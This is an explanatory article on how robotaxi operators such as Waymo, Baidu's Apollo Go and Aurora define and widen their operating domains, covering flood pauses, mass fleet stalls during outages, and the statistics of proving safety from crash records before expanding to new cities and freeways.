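Waymo's two pauses in the Bay Area in November 2026 differed in timing. The first, on 18 November, came only after streets had begun to flood. The second began at 4 a.m. on 23 November, before the worst of the weather arrived. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports that Waymo announced the second pause the day before, citing forecasts of a severe atmospheric river (a band of moist air that can bring very heavy rain), unusually high tides and public safety advisories. The city had also asked people to avoid nonessential travel.

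A pause like the second doesn't depend on any car judging the depth of water. If the forecast is wrong, the operator loses a day of rides, whereas a false alarm on the road can leave a car stopped in a traffic lane. For floods, acting on the forecast seems clearly better than relying on the car, even though it stops service on many dry streets.

### Was the flood outside the domain?

The flooded road in San Antonio was arguably outside the car's domain, since even a Level 5 car might have to pull over there. On this view, the car left its domain at the edge of the water and then failed to carry out its fallback.

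But Waymo's own filing suggests that at least some conditions with a raised flood risk were inside the approved scope until the interim remedy changed it to exclude them. The phrase "all rain" in its California domain statement doesn't exclude floods either. And a driver who is competent in heavy rain has to recognise an impassable lane and stop, as they would for a fallen tree.

The second reading is more convincing. The road and the weather were inside the domain, and the car failed at part of the driving task there. It should have stopped either way, but the fix depends on which reading is right. Better boundaries might be enough if the flood was outside the domain. If the failure happened inside it, Waymo also has to change how the car responds to water, because a burst water main can flood a road on a dry day, when no weather limit applies.

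The classification also affects the safety record. If an operator could decide after each failure that it happened outside the domain, and then redraw the boundary to match, its record inside the domain would never show a failure.

### When many cars stop at once

One stopped robotaxi is usually a nuisance, but many can stop at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and Waymos stopped all over the city. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of cars standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

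The outage had turned off the traffic lights. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes asks a human to confirm that it is making the safest choice. The outage caused a spike in these requests and then a backlog, and some cars waited for answers in streets that were already congested.

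Suppose, for example, that 1,000 cars each request help once an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds. Answering them all takes a little over eight hours of staff time every hour, which a team of 20 can easily manage. If the traffic lights fail and each car needs help ten times an hour, the team gets 10,000 requests an hour and can answer only 2,400.

*Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025) reported that the outage also hit mobile networks. Waymo doesn't mention this in its account, so it is hard to know how much of the delay came from network problems and how much from a shortage of people. At a January meeting with state regulators, Waymo gave neither the number of stalled cars nor a timeline, according to *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (Axios, 2026).

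The city's figures are worse than Waymo's account suggests. San Francisco's county transportation authority (SFCTA) reported over 1,500 stalled robotaxis. That figure may include some cars more than once, since Waymo's recall of its driverless fleet the following spring covered only 3,791 vehicles across all its cities. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Waymos delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the outage.

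According to Waymo, its cars could handle dark traffic lights. The problem was the rule about asking a human for confirmation, which Waymo had introduced as a precaution during its early deployment and was now revising for its larger fleet. The company began sending the cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should reduce unnecessary stops, but it also removes a human check from some crossings.

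Stopped cars can also trap one another. An analysis published by the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford's law school noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote assistants handle each car separately.

Something similar happened in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026. At 8:57 p.m., police began receiving reports that robotaxis from Apollo Go, run by the technology company Baidu, were blocking roads, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). In a video cited by The Express Tribune (2026), a traffic officer said that 100 or more cars were involved. Baidu had more than 1,000 driverless cars in the city, so this was perhaps a tenth of the fleet.

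Passengers could open the doors, but some were afraid to step out into heavy traffic and called the police (Singh, *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*). One passenger was stuck on an elevated ring road and took nearly two hours to finish a 20-minute trip (Jiemian News, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*). Customer service did not answer his calls. Police reported no injuries, although videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the stopped cars.

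The cause is still uncertain. Police called it a "system failure", and the ring-road passenger's car played a recorded message citing a "network issue". Analysts quoted in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China’s Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) suggested that a cloud communication fault or a software flaw had triggered a "safe stop". 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary published in July, stated the cloud explanation as fact. That explanation is the most likely, but Baidu hasn't confirmed it.

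If that explanation is right, each car may have done what its designers intended. When a domain requires a data connection, a network outage puts every affected car outside the domain at once, and each car then tries to reach a minimal risk condition without regard to the others.

A safety analysis of a single car would miss the risk of many cars blocking lanes at once. Suppose each of 1,000 cars blocks a lane for 0.1% of the time, independently of the rest. On average, one car is blocking a lane at any moment, and the chance of 100 doing so together is practically zero. But a fault in a power grid, network or software that the cars share can make 100 of them block lanes at the same time.

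Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026) reported that China suspended new licences for Level 4 vehicles after the stoppage. San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026) reported that authorisations had resumed by late July. A draft national standard completed in June would require the on-board system to handle an unstable connection or a failure of remote assistance on its own. This is a good requirement and matches what Brettin and colleagues propose for remote operation. It would help most if the on-board system could also move the car out of the traffic lane, since 100 cars stopped in their lanes block the same roads even if the on-board system stopped them.

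Baidu's cars returned to some outlying districts of Wuhan in August. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that, as of early September, the company had not published the cause of the failure or the details of its repairs. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether the same failure would stop the cars again.

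## How much evidence a wider domain needs

Before an operator adds freeways or a new city to its domain, it has to show that its cars will be safe enough there. It may have a hundred million miles of driving from the old domain and almost none from the new one. How much the old miles count as evidence depends on how rare the harm is and how similar the two domains are.

### Zero events in n miles

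The simplest case is a record with no serious events at all. Suppose a car has the same small chance, p, of a serious event in every mile, and that what happens in one mile doesn't affect the next. Its chance of covering n miles without an event is:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

The 95% upper limit on p is the rate at which the chance of a clean record is 5%. Setting e^(−pn) to 0.05 gives pn = ln 20, or about 3, so the limit is about 3/n. For example, ten million clean miles rule out rates above 0.3 per million miles at 95% confidence, but the true rate could be anywhere below that.

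Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research institute RAND. There were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads in 2013. A fleet would therefore need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was no higher. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

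The current figure is almost the same. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* estimates 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles for 2025, so a driverless fleet would need 272 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse than human drivers. The requirement rises as human drivers get safer. At the 2024 rate of 1.19, it would have been 252 million miles. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) projects a rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, which would raise the requirement to 303 million miles if it held for a whole year.

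If one death occurs, the 95% limit rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so at the 2025 rate the fleet would need 431 million miles instead of 272 million.

Kalra and Paddock also asked how far a fleet would have to drive to measure its rate accurately, or to show that it is better than human drivers. These are their results in miles, all at 95% confidence:

| What the fleet has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
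|---|---|---|---|
| Its rate is no higher than the human rate, if it has no events | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Its rate is 20% below the human rate | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The mileage in the last row would give the fleet an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, assuming the improvement is real. Smaller improvements take many more miles to detect, and a 5% reduction in deaths would take 215 billion.

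Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety" before they release their cars. Fleets have grown a lot since then. Waymo's total rose from just over 220 million driverless miles at the end of March 2026 to 271.3 million at the end of June. At about 50 million miles a quarter, a fleet would take 16 months to drive 275 million miles and 55 years to drive 11 billion. But Waymo drove these miles after opening its service to the public, and the RAND argument was about proof before release. That argument still applies to each new domain, because the mileage count there starts near zero.

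Waymo's total is almost exactly the 272 million miles in the calculation for deaths, but this doesn't show that its cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. The 3/n limit applies only to a record without deaths, and Waymo doesn't report deaths as a separate category. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison of deaths.

### Why old miles do not settle a new domain

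An operator that pools all its miles gets an average of two rates. If s is the share of miles in the new domain, the overall rate is:

λ = (1 − s)λ_old + sλ_new

Suppose a fleet has driven 100 million miles, 2% of them in a new domain where serious events are ten times as common:

| | Old domain | New domain | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles | 98 million | 2 million | 100 million |
| Serious events per million miles | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.0236 |
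| Expected events | 1.96 | 0.4 | 2.36 |
| Chance of no event | 0.14 | 0.67 | 0.09 |

The new domain is ten times as dangerous, but the overall rate is only 18% higher than in the old domain alone. Nobody could detect that difference in so few events. A fleet that drove all 100 million miles in the old domain would have three or more serious events 32% of the time, compared with 42% for this fleet.

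Looking at the new domain separately doesn't help much yet. There is a two-in-three chance that its 2 million miles contain no serious event. Zero events in that distance would only rule out rates above 1.5 per million miles under the 3/n rule, which is 75 times the old rate. The operator would need 15 million miles without a serious event to show that the new rate is no more than ten times the old one, and 150 million to show that it is no higher than the old one.

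The average also changes as the operation grows. If the new domain's share rose from 2% to half of all miles, the overall rate would be 0.11 per million, 5.5 times the old rate, even though the cars drove no worse than before. The operator would probably discover the problem only after expanding. An operator can also improve its average by adding easy miles. Wiesbrock's testers saw the same effect when their measured accuracy changed with the mix of cats and dogs.

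To widen its domain responsibly, an operator therefore needs either a lot of driving in the new domain or good reasons to think the two rates are close.

### What lets evidence carry over

One way to find such reasons is to sort miles by road type and place, then compare only miles of the same kind. A company with 50 million miles on city streets and 1 million on freeways would make a separate claim for each, and would apply only the street result to the streets of a new city. This assumes that the categories capture whatever makes driving hard for the car. As Ryan and McDermid argue, a neural network's failures may not follow the categories people chose.

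Sorting also requires detailed logs. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe a safety monitor that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. They would label each decision with the software version and the conditions, such as a junction with traffic lights, in a city, on a dry day, at 10 to 15 metres per second. A higher speed band would be a separate category. In their example, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions in one category and gets four wrong: two unnecessary interventions and two missed dangers. If the log recorded only "four failures", an assessor could not tell how many were missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad show that claims based on such coarse logs can be dangerously optimistic, even when the assessor tries to allow cautiously for the missing detail.

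Simulation can produce millions of miles in a domain before any car drives there, and it can include dangerous situations far more often than ordinary driving would. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own driving system in place of each driver. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Such results are reliable only if simulated sensors and road users behave like real ones and the simulated situations include whatever will go wrong in the new domain. Reconstructed human crashes are unlikely to reveal failures peculiar to driverless cars, such as hundreds of them stopping during a power cut.

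An operator can also test its cars in the new domain with a trained specialist at the wheel. This produces real miles on the right roads, and takeovers by the specialist are much more common than crashes, so each mile provides more information. But reviewers have to work out what the car would have done if the specialist had not intervened. A safe outcome after the specialist brakes, for example, doesn't show that braking was necessary. The evidence therefore depends on reviewers getting this right and on takeovers being a good guide to the crashes that would happen without a specialist.

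Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, fitted models to 51 months of Waymo's records to predict the trend in takeovers per mile, and thought such models could help with planning tests. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, argue against basing safety decisions on them. The caution makes sense, because takeovers can fall when the company picks easier routes or tells its specialists to wait longer, even though neither makes the car safer.

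### Discounting old evidence

Bayesian methods put earlier evidence directly into the calculation. An assessor uses that evidence to assign a starting probability to each possible failure rate, then updates those probabilities with the test results. This gives a probability that the car is safe, whereas the 3/n limit reflects only how unlikely a clean record would be if the car were unsafe.

However, nobody can really justify a full set of starting probabilities for events this rare, and these probabilities strongly affect the answer when the data contain few or no failures. Zhao and colleagues therefore ask the assessor for only two statements. One is a confidence, θ, that the car's failure rate meets an engineering goal, ε. The other is a lower limit on that rate, because even a car with a perfect driving system can have a tyre burst. Many sets of starting probabilities fit these statements,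 and the method, which they call conservative Bayesian inference, uses whichever set gives the lowest confidence in the final claim.

Suppose the claim is that the failure rate is no more than p, where p is a looser limit than ε. After n miles without a failure, the result of Zhao and colleagues reduces to this lowest confidence:

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

In this worst case, the car either just meets its goal or is just worse than the claimed limit. Take the 2025 death rate as the limit and a hundredth of it as the goal. These are the clean miles needed to be 95% confident of the claim:

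| Confidence before road testing that the car meets its goal | Clean miles needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 69 million |
| 50% | 270 million |
| 10% | 472 million |

An assessor who is already 90% confident needs only about a quarter of the driving that the 3/n rule requires. That confidence must be based on evidence, such as simulation, the track record of similar systems, or a simple backup system that engineers can check with conventional methods. If the assessor is overconfident, the calculation is too optimistic.

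Zhao and colleagues extend the method to two unknown rates, one before and one after a change of software or environment. An assessor might know, for example, that the new environment is less demanding. A simpler calculation shows how uncertainty about such a comparison weakens the old evidence. Suppose the assessor is 95% confident that the old rate is below some limit and 80% confident that the new domain is no harder. Confidence that the new rate is below the same limit could then be as low as 75%, because the 5% and 20% doubts may add up. Operators often expand into domains that are probably harder, such as freeways or snowy cities, and for these even the 80% is difficult to defend.

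An operator can also claim only that its cars will be safe over a limited stretch of future driving, as in work by Bishop and others that Salako and Muhammad describe. The operator expands a little, collects evidence, and then makes a claim about a longer stretch. By the 3/n rule, 10 million miles without an event in a new domain give an upper limit of 0.3 events per million miles. At that rate, another million miles would bring 0.3 events on average, and another 100 million would bring 30. The record might justify the extra million but not the 100 million. This supports expanding in stages, as long as the new domain stays the same while the fleet grows. The record would not reveal a danger that appears only with a large fleet, such as hundreds of cars needing help at once.

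### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes the largest analysis of driverless crashes, using its own cars. The edition of September 2026 covers five metropolitan areas up to the end of June. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. It also reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, and 82% fewer in which an airbag went off. These are the injury crashes per million miles in each area:

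| Area | Driverless miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

Waymo takes its own crashes from the reports that operators must file with NHTSA, and counts them regardless of fault. It builds the human benchmark as follows:

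1. It takes police crash records and mileage for passenger vehicles in the same counties, without freeways.
2. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two people drive 100 miles each and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100.
3. It raises the number of injury crashes to allow for the 32% that people don't report to the police.
4. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most.

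This is only possible because police have recorded human crashes for decades, whereas robots that do household chores have no such baseline.

The choice made at each of these steps affects the result. Without the correction for unreported injuries, the benchmark would be about 2.6 and the reduction would still be about 74%. The airbag comparison uses no such correction and also gives 82%. But Waymo can't adjust for the time of day, because the mileage data are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so this could bias the comparison in either direction, depending on when Waymo's cars drive.

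Waymo's cars also travel empty between rides, so fewer people are inside to be injured. This explains some of the reduction in injuries, but probably not most of it. Waymo counts injuries to everyone involved in a crash, including pedestrians and people in other cars, and the cars' airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside.

The more serious omission is harm without contact. To match the police records, Waymo counts a crash only if something touched its car. If a stalled robotaxi makes two other cars collide, or delays an ambulance, as in the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's injury rate doesn't change.

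### Independent checks

The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers. It studied about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes that a person would normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes, than human drivers had. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates for reportable crashes as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

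Companies had to report minor scrapes that few drivers would mention to the police, so a simple count of reports would not do. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Of 736 crashes on public roads, involving Waymo and other companies, they judged only 22% reportable. Of those, 64 involved a driverless Waymo.

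This check used an independent method but relied on Waymo for the mileage. Other companies don't publish their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. Teoh and colleagues also warn that reading every description won't be sustainable as fleets grow.

The results for individual cities are less consistent. In San Francisco, IIHS found a 35% reduction, while Waymo reports 90%. The figures are compatible because IIHS counted all reportable crashes over an earlier period and Waymo counted only those with injuries. A single city's result can depend heavily on the choice of outcome and benchmark. In Austin, IIHS found a crash rate 4% higher than that of human drivers, but the sample was small.

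Insurance claims are another source of evidence. A study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo found 92% fewer bodily injury claims over 25 million miles, according to Waymo. Waymo's involvement makes this study less independent than the IIHS study, but insurance claims don't depend on what drivers tell the police.

Taken together, the evidence is strong that Waymo's cars cause fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the surface streets of these cities. The exact size of the reduction is less certain.

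### Newer cities and freeways

The headline reduction of 82% is a poor forecast for a new city, because it depends heavily on how often people crash there. Waymo's own figures allow a rough test. Applying San Francisco's 90% reduction to the human benchmark in Los Angeles would have predicted 0.25 injury crashes per million miles, but the actual figure was 0.86, more than three times as high. San Francisco's rate of 0.67 would have been a much closer prediction. Across the five areas, the human benchmark varies by a factor of 3.4 and Waymo's rate by a factor of only 1.7. Waymo's own crash rate therefore seems to carry over better, although the sample is only five areas, none with much snow.

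Serious injuries are harder to predict because they are rarer. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in crashes with serious injuries or deaths in three of the five areas, which means that it had none. The 3/n rule shows how much each of these clean records is worth, in crashes per million miles:

| Area | Human benchmark | 95% upper limit for Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Austin | 0.17 | 0.14 |
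| Atlanta | 0.22 | 0.35 |

In Los Angeles, the clean record is good evidence that Waymo does better than human drivers. In Austin, it is just enough evidence to show this. In Atlanta, Waymo's true rate of such crashes could be higher than that of human drivers, and its clean record could be luck. Human drivers would average about two such crashes over the same distance, and would have none about 15% of the time. Waymo calls its data "unequivocal", which is too strong for Atlanta.

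The analysis does not cover newer cities. Waymo includes a city only after driving enough miles there for a statistical comparison. Atlanta first appeared in the June 2026 edition, and Dallas and Houston, where Waymo opened its service to everyone in August 2026, are not among the five areas. The rule is reasonable because small samples can mislead, as the IIHS result for Austin probably did, but it means that the public sees a city's results only after the cars have driven millions of miles there. San Antonio, where the flood swept a car into a creek, isn't in the analysis either, and that incident would not count as an injury crash anyway because the car was empty.

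The comparison also leaves out freeways. Waymo says it has too few freeway miles for a meaningful comparison and plans to report them separately once it has more. The IIHS study has no freeway data either, because Waymo ran no driverless cars on freeways during the study period. About 22% of the crashes that human drivers report to the police happen on freeways, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). These results therefore cannot show whether the cars can safely navigate construction zones and emergency vehicles on freeways, which California now wants Waymo to demonstrate, according to the Los Angeles Times.

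New software raises a similar problem. The 271.3 million miles combine many versions, and the latest quarter contributed less than a fifth of the total. If a recent update had made the cars worse, the older miles would hide part of the change, as in the mixture calculation. Waymo replies that splitting the miles by version would leave too few for each comparison, and that researchers routinely pool different versions of technologies such as automatic emergency braking. Pooling is fair for judging the technology's overall effect, but it doesn't help with a decision about the version that will drive in the next city.

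Waymo decides whether a release is ready using a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated domain. It treats the crash record as a later check on that process, not as enough to justify expansion by itself, and argues that good results build confidence that the process will work in new areas. Results from the five areas support this for ordinary city streets. But Waymo used the same process to release cars that drove into flood water and into closed freeway lanes, so the process deserves less trust where a new domain contains hazards that were rare in the old one.

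## How operators widen a domain step by step

Waymo collects its evidence for a new city in stages. It first drives with a person at the wheel, then without one, and only then with passengers from outside the company.

### From mapping to open access

| Stage | What the operator can check | What Waymo makes public |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping, with a person driving | Lanes, signs, signals and local road rules | The start of the work |
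| Autonomous driving with a specialist at the wheel | How often the specialist takes over, and why | That the tests happen |
| Comparison with a baseline | Whether the car drives worse here than in established cities | That it makes the comparison, but not the baseline or the pass mark |
| Driverless trips for employees | Pick-ups, remote assistance and recovery of stopped cars | The approximate start |
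| Invited riders | Waiting times and reliability as demand grows | The service area, and sometimes rider numbers |
| Open access | The same, at full demand | The date |

Waymo's first step in Detroit was supervised mapping drives, according to Particle's *Waymo to Launch Robotaxis in San Diego, Las Vegas and Detroit*. According to Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready*, the company later compares its driving in a new city with a "proven baseline", looks for local peculiarities, adjusts the software where necessary and releases the update to the fleet. Waymo says these peculiarities are "becoming fewer with every city", but it gives no numbers.

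An invented example shows what such a comparison can detect. If specialists in established cities have to take over once every 20,000 miles, the operator would expect 15 takeovers in 300,000 miles in an equally hard new city. It decides to investigate if there are 23 or more. An equally hard city would reach that threshold by chance about 3% of the time. A city with twice the takeover rate would reach it 92% of the time, but one with a 30% higher rate would reach it only 24% of the time. The comparison therefore detects big local problems much more reliably than modest ones, and it provides almost no information about a hazard that occurs once in a million miles.

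The next stage, driverless trips for employees, is short. On 8 July 2026, Waymo announced that it would soon start these trips in Denver, San Diego, Tampa and Las Vegas. The first three cities had public riders on 1 September, so their employee stage lasted less than eight weeks. If 50 cars each drove 150 miles a day over that period, they would cover about 410,000 miles. Even if they had no injury crashes, by the 3/n rule their true rate could still be as high as 7.3 per million miles, which is above the human benchmark in all five areas Waymo has analysed. Waymo can use this stage to test whether the service works, but not to show that the cars are safe in a new city.

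Waymo itself decides when to take the next step, within whatever permits a state requires. The driving system goes through a formal safety review before deployment, and Waymo has published the acceptance criteria it uses. But when the company opened Dallas and Houston to everyone in August, it announced the number of riders so far (nearly 150,000 and more than 100,000), which shows demand for the service, and no local results from the review. Outsiders know the order of the steps and the kinds of criteria, but not by what margin the cars met those criteria in any particular city.

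Kodiak, a self-driving truck company, discloses a little more by publishing a readiness score for long-haul driving. The score stood at 96% on 6 October 2026, up 12 points since February, according to FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes*. Kodiak plans driverless runs between Dallas and Houston for IKEA by the end of the year. A public score lets outsiders see whether a company launches before reaching its own target. It is less useful for judging risk, because the missing 4% could be paperwork or the ability to handle a blown tyre.

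### From Phoenix to 15 cities

Waymo's expansion mixes new cities with new kinds of road and new levels of access:

| Date | Change | Cities with public driverless rides |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Invited riders in Phoenix, with a safety driver | 0 |
| 2018 | Commercial service in Phoenix, with a safety driver | 0 |
| 2020 | Driverless rides in Phoenix | 1 |
| 2022 | San Francisco | 2 |
| 2024 | Los Angeles | 3 |
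| By September 2025 | Austin and Atlanta; airport rides in Phoenix | 5 |
| November 2025 | California freeways; winter testing in Michigan already under way | 5 |
| January 2026 | Miami | 6 |
| February 2026 | Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando | 10 |
| April 2026 | Nashville | 11 |
| May to July 2026 | Freeway driving pauses, then resumes | 11 |
| 1 September 2026 | Denver, San Diego and Tampa | 14 |
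| 14 September 2026 | Las Vegas | 15 |
| 14 October 2026 | San Antonio airport; open access in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa | 15 |
| 11 November 2026 | Freeway rides stop in every city | 15 |

The Phoenix dates come from *Waymo*, an unofficial compilation by kvynlim. Miami's date comes from Centrum.cz's *Tesla Cybercab nemá volant ani pedály a přesto už jezdí po ulicích* (2026), and most of the later dates come from Waymo's announcements.

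Published counts of Waymo's cities don't always match. Waymo's *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026) gave 14 on 1 September. When Las Vegas opened on 14 September, Clubic's *Waymo débarque à Las Vegas avec ses taxis sans conducteur* called it the fifteenth city, but Herger (2026), in *Waymo Launches Robotaxi Service in Las Vegas*, counted 16 metropolitan areas that day. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026) gave 15 on 3 November. Two weeks later, Aguilar Prieto (2026) gave 13 "operating areas" in CNN's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. In early December, UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, relaying TechCrunch, again gave 15. Adding up the launches also gives 15, which is probably the best figure. Outlets may be splitting or merging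 neighbouring cities, or leaving out those that still require an invitation.

Waymo itself has blurred the distinction between invitation-only and public service. In July it described "over 10 cities where anyone can simply download an app" and get a ride. It was then serving 11 cities, but Dallas, Houston and San Antonio were still open only to invited riders, so at most eight were open to anyone.

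A count also gives equal weight to very different services. Axios' *Waymo officially launches in Denver on Tuesday* (2026) reported that Waymo's first Denver service area covered 60 square miles, with dozens of vehicles. The Bay Area's reached 350 square miles in November, according to KALW's *Waymo expands service in South Bay* (2026), nearly six times as large. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Invites Riders in 3 New Cities! Now In 14* (2026) notes that Waymo serves only part of each city it enters, as initial robotaxi services generally do.

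### How much faster the stages have become

In Phoenix, Waymo took about three years to go from its first invited riders to its first driverless rides. Those early rides had a safety driver, so Waymo was learning to run a taxi service and to drive at the same time. In Denver, the whole sequence took one year. Waymo's vehicles arrived in September 2025, according to Axios' *Waymo's self-driving vehicles debut in Denver* (2025), and the first public riders got into driverless cars on 1 September 2026.

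The wait between invited riders and open access varies more:

| City | Invited riders from | Open to everyone | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Antonio | February 2026 | 14 October | About 8 months |
| Houston | February 2026 | 20 August | About 6 months |
| Dallas | February 2026 | 4 August | Over 5 months |
| Nashville | April 2026 | 25 June | 2 to 3 months |
| San Diego and Tampa | 1 September 2026 | 14 October | 43 days |

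San Antonio had the longest wait. Flood water swept away an empty Waymo there in April, which may be why. But Waymo gave no reason in its October announcement, *From the road* (2026), and a shortage of cars or depot space could also explain the longer wait.

Shorter intervals can mean that the system has improved or that the company has lowered its standards, and outsiders can't tell which until something goes wrong. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, is the usual warning. In 2023 it was running driverless cars in San Francisco, Phoenix and Austin while preparing to launch in several more cities. On 2 October, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Its software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact.

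Pulling over is an ordinary way to reach a minimal risk condition, and Cruise's cars relied on the same kind of fallback in every city, so each launch spread the weakness further. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, the company halted driverless service everywhere, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Staying longer in one city might not have revealed such a rare sequence of events, but it would have exposed fewer people to the fault.

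### Why a new city can be easier than a new road

Adding a city greatly expands the service area, but the car may need few new abilities to drive there. When Waymo announced Las Vegas in November 2025, its *From the road* (2025) called the driving there "familiar" and similar to that in cities where the company already operated. The lanes, signals and speeds are much like those in Phoenix. Most of the differences are local, such as the pick-up areas at casinos and the crowds on the Strip.

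Freeways change the driving task because traffic moves faster. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car braking at the same rate needs almost seven times as much distance to stop from 65 miles per hour as from 25. It therefore has to recognise a closed lane or a stationary vehicle from much farther away. Stopping in the lane is also a far more dangerous fallback when the traffic behind is moving at 65.

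Waymo adds a new road type in stages, even in a city where it already operates. It started driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022 but did not put its robotaxis on California freeways until November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reports that the company paused freeway driving the following May, after cars entered construction sites, and resumed in July. At its widest, the freeway service covered the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. In August, Waymo was about to start driverless freeway tests in Dallas, which it called the "final step" before offering the routes to the public.

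Waymo (2022) had used handling construction zones as its example of a skill that carries over, arguing that any driver should be prepared for them, whether in a truck on an interstate or in a passenger car in San Francisco. This is true of drivers in general, but the freeway incidents suggest that Waymo's cars had not carried the skill over from city streets well enough.

Operators also widen a domain by adding weather conditions. Waymo (2023) described software releases that let the whole fleet handle heavier fog and rain, so one update can widen the domain in every city at once. Snow and ice have taken longer. On one day in November 2025, Waymo announced 2026 launches in Detroit, Las Vegas and San Diego. It had tested in Detroit during winter and in Michigan's Upper Peninsula, and claimed "great strides" in heavier snow, according to Stocktwits' *Waymo To Launch Robotaxi Services In San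 Diego, Las Vegas, Detroit*. Las Vegas and San Diego opened in September, but Detroit was not among the 15 cities at the start of December.

Snow is one possible reason, but Waymo also needed state approval in Michigan and may have preferred to put its cars elsewhere. Its launch in Denver, which gets plenty of snow, doesn't settle the question because the service opened in warm weather, at the beginning of September. To show how its cars handle icy streets in January, Waymo would have to publish how often it suspends the Denver service over a whole winter.

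Adding an airport depends less on driving ability, because a car that can drive to the terminal may still have no right to stop there. Waymo served Phoenix's airport before September 2025, when it also got permission to operate at San Francisco's, according to Tech Brew's *Waymo to start offering rides at airports in San Francisco* (2025). In November 2026, riders in Los Angeles still couldn't take a Waymo to the city's main airport. An airport representative had said that service would wait for a new passenger train, which won't open before February 2027.

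### Aurora: routes, hours and weather

Aurora's driverless trucks haul freight between fixed terminals, so the company can widen its domain one route at a time. It began in spring 2025 between Dallas and Houston, in daylight and good weather. It added night driving that summer and a route between Fort Worth and El Paso in the autumn. Early in 2026, it extended its network to Phoenix and began driving in rain.

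The order matters because some of these steps depend on others. Dallas to Houston is about 240 miles, which a truck can cover in four hours of daylight. Fort Worth to Phoenix is roughly 1,000 miles, which takes almost 17 hours at an average of 60 miles per hour. That is longer than daylight ever lasts in Texas, so Aurora needed night driving before it could run the route without stopping. A truck on a longer route is also more likely to encounter rain, and if it can't drive in rain, it might have to wait hundreds of miles from either terminal.

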